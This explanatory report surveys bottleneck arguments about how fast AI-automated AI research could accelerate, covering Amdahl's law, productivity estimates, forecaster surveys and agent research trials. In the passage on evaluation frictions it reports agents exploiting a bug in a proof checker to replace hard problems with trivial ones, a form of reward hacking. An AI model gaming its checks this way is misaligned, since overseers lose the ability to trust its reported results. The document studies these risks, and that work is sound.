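# Bottleneck arguments for expecting automated AI research to stay gradual

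## What does it mean for automated AI research to stay gradual?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of the people who build AI, either part of it under human direction or all of it. In late 2026 the automation is partial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy institute RAND, gives a similar picture. Several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

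Sarma and colleagues call it unclear how much faster AI improves as a result, because developers do not report systematically on how much of the work AI does or how much of new models' gains come from AI's ideas. Some developers and forecasters expect a moderate gain, mainly because research has bottlenecks, which are inputs it needs that do not grow when AI supplies more thinking. Others expect each gain to speed up the next. The disagreement reached the British parliament in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute to a committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", though it also said it was highly uncertain about where the present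 course leads.

### How developers build a model

A model is the trained network behind a product like a chatbot. Work on a new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new way to filter training data, or a guess about why the last model fails at some kind of task. Coming up with ideas mostly takes thought, plus knowledge of what earlier experiments found. A researcher then tries an idea on a small model, which means writing and debugging code, finding or generating a dataset, and using a modest amount of computing power.

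Many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so developers retest the promising ones in bigger experiments. These take much more computing power and time, and engineers have to spread the work over many machines and watch for failures. The developer then commits a great deal of hardware and data to the main training run for a single model, often for months. People have to monitor the run, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes this monitoring as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Once the model is trained, the developer evaluates its abilities and dangers, which takes test tasks, more computing power, and people who can interpret the results. Releasing the model requires servers to run it for users, and provides data on how it handles real work. Those data and the evaluation results suggest the next ideas.

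Four inputs recur in this cycle: cognitive labour, experiment compute, time and data. Cognitive labour is the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power that a developer spends on testing ideas, as opposed to training the final model or serving users. AI adds directly to cognitive labour, and most of the argument is about whether it can also make better use of the other three.

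AI also doesn't add evenly to all kinds of cognitive labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government and academia. The report divides the work roughly by job title. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, find bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineers' tasks, especially coding, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for the higher-level work of proposing experiments and setting direction. However, Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment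 in which AI systems did a task closer to the scientists' work. The systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases did so better than human experts.

### The feedback loop

A better model can do more research, which yields a still better model. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in a 1965 essay that once a machine smarter than any human existed, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

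The modern version starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training is finished, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the developer of a leading model of that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. If each copy could do what a top researcher does, the developer would have a larger research staff than any in history.

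The number of copies is a poor guide to how many human researchers they equal, because the first systems able to do all of the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, as Forethought points out, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. The computation needed would then fall as the software became more efficient, so this looks more like a delay than an obstacle.

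People in the field often call the loop recursive self-improvement when it runs without human intervention. Such a loop doesn't necessarily lead to dramatic progress. Each round of improvement makes the AI researchers more productive but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty, AI's own contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating, and the loop sustains itself. Progress speeds up at first and then slows if the difficulty grows faster. A software intelligence explosion is the extreme version of the self-sustaining case, in which better software alone produces runaway acceleration on fixed hardware. When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he didn't address whether productivity would grow faster than difficulty.

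### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI makes AI research "three times faster" can mean at least three different things, and a threefold speedup in one sense does not imply a threefold speedup in another.

The smallest in scope is the speed of one worker or one task. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, a successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues also quote an account from the developer Anthropic in which security engineers resolve certain problems, which used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading through code, three times as fast as before. These are real gains, but they are gains on selected tasks, and a person who codes ten times faster but then waits two days for an experiment to finish does not get ten times as much done in a week. Toner and colleagues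 also note a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases, and Chan and colleagues warn that high benchmark scores may not turn into equal gains in productivity because of the frictions of a real workplace.

Software progress is the rate at which better algorithms, data and training methods improve AI while the quantity of hardware stays fixed. One way to measure it is by how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance shrinks. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is a midpoint between two figures. The efficiency of training language models doubles roughly every eight months, which leaves out improvements that developers add after the main training run, and the cost of running the models halves roughly every four months, which includes some savings unrelated to software. The estimate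 is rough and doesn't capture wholly new abilities.

The research speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole improve than they would have without AI's help, and it is the quantity that matters for gradualness. Capabilities improve through better software and through more and better chips, so a speedup in software progress produces a smaller speedup overall.

Suppose that hardware and software each supply half of progress. To make it concrete, say that each adds two doublings a year to the effective computing power behind the best models, for four doublings in all. Now let software progress run ten times faster while hardware carries on as before. Software supplies twenty doublings, hardware still supplies two, and the total is twenty-two where it used to be four. The whole moves 5.5 times faster:

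research speedup = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5

By the same calculation, doubling the pace of software progress gives a research speedup of only 1.5. A speedup of 3 requires software progress to be five times faster, and a speedup of 10 requires it to be nineteen times faster. The calculation assumes an even split between hardware and software and treats the two as independent. They are not quite independent, since more hardware also lets researchers run more experiments. In this example, hardware reduces the overall speedup but doesn't cap it. If software progress were a hundred times faster, overall progress would be about fifty times faster.

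Forethought guesses that if AI took over all the research, software efficiency would double every month or two, instead of every six months. Software progress would then be three to six times faster. By this sum, with an even split, the research speedup would be between 2 and 3.5. That is modest by the standards of people who take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it describes only the opening stage, and they worry about the stage after it.

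### Which speeds count as gradual

"Gradual" is best taken to mean that capabilities improve at about one to three times the pace they would without AI's help. This is the low end of the range under dispute. In the middle, progress is three to ten times as fast, so a year could bring close to a decade of progress at the old pace. At the top is runaway growth, in which the multiple itself keeps rising.

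These differences in pace matter to anyone who has to check models for danger. If a developer runs a full set of safety tests every three months, then at three times the old pace, its models change as much between tests as they used to in nine months. At ten times the old pace, they change as much as they used to in two and a half years.

A steady speedup and an accelerating one can look the same at first. If AI doubles the pace of progress this year and the pace stays doubled, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the multiple itself doubles each year, from two to four to eight, three years bring fourteen years' worth. A finding that research now moves twice as fast is therefore compatible with both a gradual future and a runaway one, and telling them apart requires a series of measurements or an argument about the feedback loop in AI research.

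Progress can also be fast without an explosion. Forethought works through a case in which the software doubling time starts at one month and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The feedback loop weakens from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Ordinary improvements that build on one another could also produce an explosion if they came quickly, without any sudden jump.

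Human involvement is also not enough to show that progress is gradual. Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation might go, and in two of them people stay closely involved. In one, AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot come up with whole new research programmes, and progress stays at a manageable pace because the work left to people slows it down. In the other, people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, but progress may still be very rapid.

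### What a bottleneck argument claims

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentator's essay from February 2026, forecasts that each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, as AI agents join the human staff. Almost nobody thinks that a workforce a hundred times larger would make research a hundred times faster, and bottleneck arguments are attempts to explain why it wouldn't.

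The general argument is that research needs several inputs together, and automation makes one of them, cognitive labour, very cheap and plentiful while leaving the supply of at least one other about the same. Past some point, more cognitive labour cannot substitute for the scarce input, so it adds little, and the pace of research settles near what the scarce input allows. For example, a laboratory with enough computing power for a hundred experiments a week can still run only a hundred if automated researchers propose ten times as many as before. It can choose the best hundred from a longer list and design each one with more care, so it gains something, but less than a factor of ten.

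The example also shows how such an argument could be wrong. Perhaps better choices matter more than they seem to, or clever researchers find ways to get the same answer from an experiment that needs less computing power, in which case thinking does replace computing power. The scarce input may be scarce only for a while. The ceiling may also be real but high. An argument that the research speedup will stay below 20 rules out runaway growth but gives no reason to expect gradual progress, so for each bottleneck one has to ask both whether it exists and at what speed it starts to limit research.

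Past experience is a limited guide to bottlenecks, because an input does not limit anything until the other inputs have outgrown it. Toner and colleagues found that this kept the two sides at the workshop from settling much. If no bottleneck has appeared yet, there may be none, or it may not have taken effect. When one does appear, people interpret it differently. Their example is the trouble models had in 2025 using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software tools around the model and predict that it will catch up quickly once the tools improve.

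Most of the debate concerns five possible bottlenecks. The most familiar is work that AI cannot yet do. If people must still do some tasks, the whole process can go only as fast as they finish them. The second is compute for experiments, which is the laboratory example above at the scale of a company's data centres. The third is serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. For example, a training run has to finish before anyone can study the result, and adding workers does not shorten the wait. Data may also run short, particularly data on how real tasks turn out in the world, which a company cannot produce just by thinking. The last, diminishing returns, differs from the others because it does not require a shortage of anything. Each further improvement takes more research than the one before, so even a laboratory with plenty of everything could see its gains shrink.

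## Who expects only a moderate speedup, and on what grounds?

People who expect a moderate speedup usually rely on one or two of the five bottlenecks, rarely all five. They also disagree about what will stay slow: work inside laboratories, the arrival of machines far smarter than people, or the effect on everyone else.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that runaway self-improvement requires three conditions: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each round must bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction will break down all three. He expects models to become central to building models, but he also expects each extra agent and unit of computing power to bring more waste and repetition. He predicts that, in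 hindsight, progress will seem "more linear than exponential".

Lambert's main reason for expecting only a moderate speedup is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are already good at reducing a single number, such as a model's error on a set of test text. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and a leading developer has to improve many things at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a network that predicts text into a usable product) lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, where it is easy to make the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, an earlier attempt to have algorithms search for better network designs, which never changed his job.

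Lambert also doubts that a developer can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher who runs three or four agents gains a lot, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Putting an AI in charge of the agents may not help much, because copies of similar models tend to find similar solutions. He concludes that the final limit will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. His point about similar copies is plausible but unsettled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

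Company politics is another source of friction, though Lambert says it has only a minor effect on the rate of improvement. People decide which projects get computing power, and he doubts they would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

Lambert still expects 2026 to bring a huge step forward. He thinks AI will take over the engineering and then the routine research, such as choosing a model's settings and running minor experiments. He sees no equally simple step after that, because going further would take discoveries that open up a new approach to AI, and he doubts that systems built for steady improvement will make them. He bases all of this on his experience of training models. He doesn't estimate how much each friction slows research, so we can't tell from his argument whether research will go twice as fast or five times as fast. His forecast covers only "a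 few years".

### Other sceptics outside the large developers

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help. But he doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each further gain gets harder.

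Naam also separates fields by how easily a machine can check its own answers. In chess or formal mathematics, a computer can generate endless practice problems and mark them almost perfectly, so he expects superhuman ability there and thinks it has partly arrived. He doesn't think superhuman ability in these fields automatically brings superhuman judgment elsewhere. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

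*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, concerns a gap in the usual calculation. If algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort has grown, the feedback loop looks strong enough to explode. But automation could make research effort grow extremely quickly, and then it may matter much more how far researchers can divide the work and do it in parallel. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 growth model by Ege Erdil, who has also written for Epoch AI, and his co-authors. The model connects AI's capabilities with the economic inputs they require and with economic growth.

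The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a claim mainly about society in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, AI may have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. Kapoor has also sketched how research itself might go. Toner and colleagues adapted one of his posts for their diagrams of the two futures in which people stay closely involved because AI cannot do some of the work, whether existing or new.

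In the Technologik newsletter essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, another writer complains that people often acknowledge frictions but treat them as secondary because they assume a capable enough system will find a way around them. The essay argues for diminishing returns only within the current approach to AI. The writer expects AI to help find new approaches over the coming decade, at first with researchers and agents working together.

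All of these writers doubt that a runaway is close, but that is a weaker claim than saying that progress will be gradual.

### What developers have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered an early version of the bottleneck argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He borrowed the idea of a marginal return from economics, meaning what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs.

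He guessed that five things would limit even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a possible lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints imposed by people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He thought such a system would find ways around many of these limits over time. His examples come mostly from biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Even there, he thought more talented researchers could make the major discoveries at least ten times as fast.

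In a footnote, Amodei applied the idea to AI research and wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, though with a smaller effect than people might imagine. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that he gives no argument for why progress should stop near the level of the best humans. The objection has some force, because the limits he describes apply only partly to AI research. AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide, but they still need hardware and have to learn from one experiment before they design the next.

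By June 2026 Anthropic was much less reassuring. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, either because more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic includes this case "for completeness" and considers it unlikely, since it has not yet seen progress slow on any capability it can measure.

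Anthropic says it is probably heading into the second future, where AI does much of the development while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Its description of this future is the closest it comes to a bottleneck argument. It cites Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole, and gives two examples of its own. AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and employees have more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. But Anthropic also expects gains to compound in this future, to the point where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

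In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. People mostly oversee and check the work.

Anthropic also answers Lambert's point about new approaches. Big ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is increasingly good at that. So Anthropic thinks progress would accelerate even if AI never acquired good research judgment. However, Anthropic says in the same passage that progress depends largely on how many experiments a developer can run and how quickly the results come back. Progress would then be limited by computing power and time rather than by people, and it remains unclear how high that limit is.

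Genewein and colleagues are concerned with a later period, after AI has reached human level across most tasks, and with what might slow its progress from there towards superintelligence, which they describe as AI more capable than large organisations of people. They list seven possible frictions and pair each with something that might counteract it:

- **Data:** Developers may run out of good training data, though AI could generate more through simulation and practice.
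- **Money and natural resources:** Investment, chips and energy may not keep up, unless AI earns enough to pay for them or becomes more efficient.
- **Limits of neural networks:** The current approach may not be enough, in which case AI could help to look for a better one.
- **Harder research:** Each advance may take more effort, but AI can also supply more effort.
- **Concepts:** AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Large groups of AI systems might still achieve more than any one of them.
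- **Evaluation:** Developers may lack good tests for systems that outperform people, although AI could help write them.
- **Deliberate slowdown:** Accidents or public opposition might lead governments to limit progress, while competition between countries pushes the other way.

They don't rank the seven, because they find it hard to tell which would halt progress and which would only slow it, but they do play some down. They call the growing difficulty of research "perhaps only a minor friction", because a developer could start twenty times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks, while training people takes years. This applies to the thinking part of research, and they accept that AI researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

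They worry more about evaluation, which they call one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. If automated researchers exploited the tests that are supposed to guide their work in the same way, scores would go up without the models improving.

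Neither Anthropic nor these DeepMind researchers claim that progress will be gradual. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and expects compounding gains with people still in charge. The DeepMind researchers list reasons for a slowdown without saying how much each matters, and write that they can't rule out further acceleration. Developers now also warn publicly about such acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that systems might become able to help build their own successors "in the near future". Axios also reports that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

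### What forecasters and researchers expect

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the answers of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting platform.

METR asked mainly about effective compute, which counts gains from hardware and algorithms together. It asked how likely effective compute was to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

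The deadline partly explains these numbers, so they are weaker evidence for gradual progress than they appear. If 2027 went at the old pace, 2028 alone would have to bring five years' worth of progress to count. A forecaster could therefore expect a sharp acceleration in 2029 and still answer "unlikely".

METR also asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimate was 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Much of the experts' caution therefore seems to come from doubt that AI will be able to replace researchers in time. Some superforecasters stayed much more sceptical even then,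 which is closer to a belief in bottlenecks.

The survey is weak evidence because it had 18 participants. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR warns that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

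Participants cited computing power more often than any other constraint, in 11 interviews. Some of them saw it as an engineering problem that developers could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth. Participants cited data in five interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

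Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 16 of whom expressed scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many of the sceptics evidently still worry about it.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Neither group's view is easy to take at face value. Lab researchers have seen firsthand how earlier objections failed, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, which have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. The sample also wasn't random, and a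 single author developed the categories for the interviews.

### Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. In the fast picture, AI might at first make research 20 per cent more productive, then ten times as productive, then a hundred times, as it takes over more of the work. The faster progress soon removes any bottlenecks. In a slower picture, AI takes over just as much of the work, but the feedback loop between better AI and faster research doesn't sustain itself, so a high degree of automation wouldn't show which picture is right.

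The two sides also disagree about what automation has shown so far. People who expect fast progress point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. Most participants agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it now.

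The best-known advocates of the fast view don't deny that research has bottlenecks. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought analysis of a software intelligence explosion, builds economic models to work out when the feedback loop would overcome them. Daniel Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. Naam acknowledges that the group behind a related project still expects roughly that future and thinks events have followed the scenario more closely than the group had predicted. Clark and Favaro suggest that research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. If they are right, an argument based on the need for human judgment would hold only until AI acquires that judgment, while limits on computing power and time would remain.

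| Who | Which bottlenecks | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Work that needs human judgment, time for experiments, diminishing returns from more agents | Large gains, but roughly linear progress for a few years |
| Naam | Diminishing returns, and weaker judgment where answers are hard to check | Very fast progress, with no runaway unless there is a conceptual breakthrough |
| Epoch AI | Limits on how far researchers can work in parallel | A possible delay to runaway growth |
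| Narayanan and Kapoor | Work that AI cannot do, including new kinds of work | Change at a pace to which society can adapt |
| Amodei in 2024 | The speed of the outside world, data, complexity, human constraints, physical laws | AI helps to build better AI, with less effect than people imagine |
| Anthropic in 2026 | Human direction and review, then computing power if AI takes over fully | Compounding gains, with a stall unlikely |
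| Genewein and colleagues | Seven frictions, including data, resources, harder research and evaluation | No firm forecast |
| Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues | Mostly computing power and good ideas, sometimes data | Divided, with more scepticism among academics |

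## How much does automating part of the work speed up the whole?

Many of the sceptics' arguments depend on work that people must still do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes her 2 hours and the rest of the job still takes 20, so she finishes the week's work in 22 hours, about 1.8 times as fast as before.

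Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, covers the general case. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 10. If AI sped up 80 per cent of the job tenfold, the whole would go 3.6 times as fast. Further increases in AI's speed help less and less, because p/s shrinks towards zero while 1 − p stays the same. The overall speedup can therefore never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when AI helps with half of the work and 5 when it helps with 80 per cent.

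It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. The share p is the fraction of working time that the tasks took before AI helped with them, not AI's share of what a company produces today. The speedup s has to account for the time a person spends explaining the task and checking the answer. An agent that writes a program in one minute doesn't save much time if its user needs an hour to find out whether the program works.

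### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day that spring as they had before AI agents. It warns that the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Neither figure can be used as a value for p or s.

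Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One reader objected that good engineers take responsibility for what they merge, so the guess could be right only if the quality of merged code had fallen a long way. But code can work well and still be of little value. Staff at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check.

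Review also takes time. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, looked at code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them. AI can do some of the reviewing, but other reviewers still need to catch what it misses. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

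Faster coding doesn't help a researcher decide what to try. One Anthropic employee said that people currently come up with the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

### What a fourfold gain in productivity would mean

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

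Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) argues that "four times as productive" could mean very different things. A serial labour acceleration of four means AI helps the company as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. A parallel labour acceleration of four means AI helps as much as having four times as many employees of the same quality. Parallel acceleration is worth much less, because more employees have to divide up the work and keep each other informed.

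Employees may instead have estimated how many times longer their current work would take without AI. That ratio can be far higher than either kind of acceleration. For example, someone might do 39 hours of ordinary work in a week and spend one more hour having AI build a tool that would have taken 41 hours by hand. The same work would take 80 hours without AI, so she seems to be working twice as fast. But if the tool is worth no more than an hour of her ordinary work, she has gained nothing. Anthropic tried to exclude this by asking about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, but it admits that many respondents may not have thought hard about such subtleties.

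Redwood's own guess was a serial acceleration of about 1.55, which it held with low confidence. It also estimated what a given acceleration would do to AI progress, in two steps. Research progress depends on both labour and experiment compute, and Redwood guesses that it grows with labour to the power 0.55. Four times the labour then gives about 2.15 times the research progress. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which don't speed up:

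research speedup = (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Redwood estimates that a twofold research speedup would require a serial acceleration of about 5.3. Anthropic had said a twofold speedup would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Redwood considers far too high if "uplift" means serial acceleration. However, Redwood's estimate depends heavily on the exponent, for which it considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a serial acceleration of four gives a research speedup of between 1.3 and 2.1.

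Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated a larger speedup, starting from the eightfold increase in merged code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that people divide their time sensibly. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research.

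Amdahl's law would give a ceiling of 2 here, because it treats coding and other work as things that research needs in fixed proportions. Kwa allows for other cases with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which in his model says how easily more code can make up for a shortage of other work. If coding becomes g times faster per hour, then

uplift = (0.5 × g^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this formula is Amdahl's law, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, however quickly they could write it. An eightfold increase in code therefore rules out the strict version of the law, if today's code is as valuable per line as the old code.

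Between the extremes, Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely depends on σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), the eightfold increase implies that coding is 23 times faster and that people spend 17 per cent of their time on it. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), coding is about five times faster and takes up 83 per cent of their time. Either way, the uplift is between 2.7 and 3. After allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, he estimates about 2.5.

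The weak point in Kwa's estimate of the uplift is its assumption about the value of a line of code. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that the real increase in output might be only 2.5-fold after also removing code of very low value. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of 1.6, almost exactly Redwood's guess. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to eight times that level. This is a good answer on wordiness, but it doesn't address the low-value code.

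Surveys can't settle the matter. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Some of the slowdown was due to inexperience with the tools. In a later survey by METR (2026), engineers and researchers estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees were reporting gains of up to twelvefold in informal polls by October, which METR considered very weak evidence.

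The dispute between Redwood and Kwa makes fairly little difference to the pace of AI as a whole. By Redwood's formula, a serial acceleration of 1.55 gives a research speedup of about 1.2, and one of 2.5 gives about 1.4. Both speedups are well within the gradual range. However, METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, which suggests that such estimates may have been too low.

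### Can agents answer an open research question?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project rather than speed up parts of one. For what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables and spreadsheets is being given data that no longer resemble the data it is meant for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

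The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

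Both agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, discarded them all within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days writing a paper to argue that no such detector could exist. One author called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient with early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

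A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it used up its budget in just over two days. The similarity makes it less likely that the first result was due to one model or one set of software tools.

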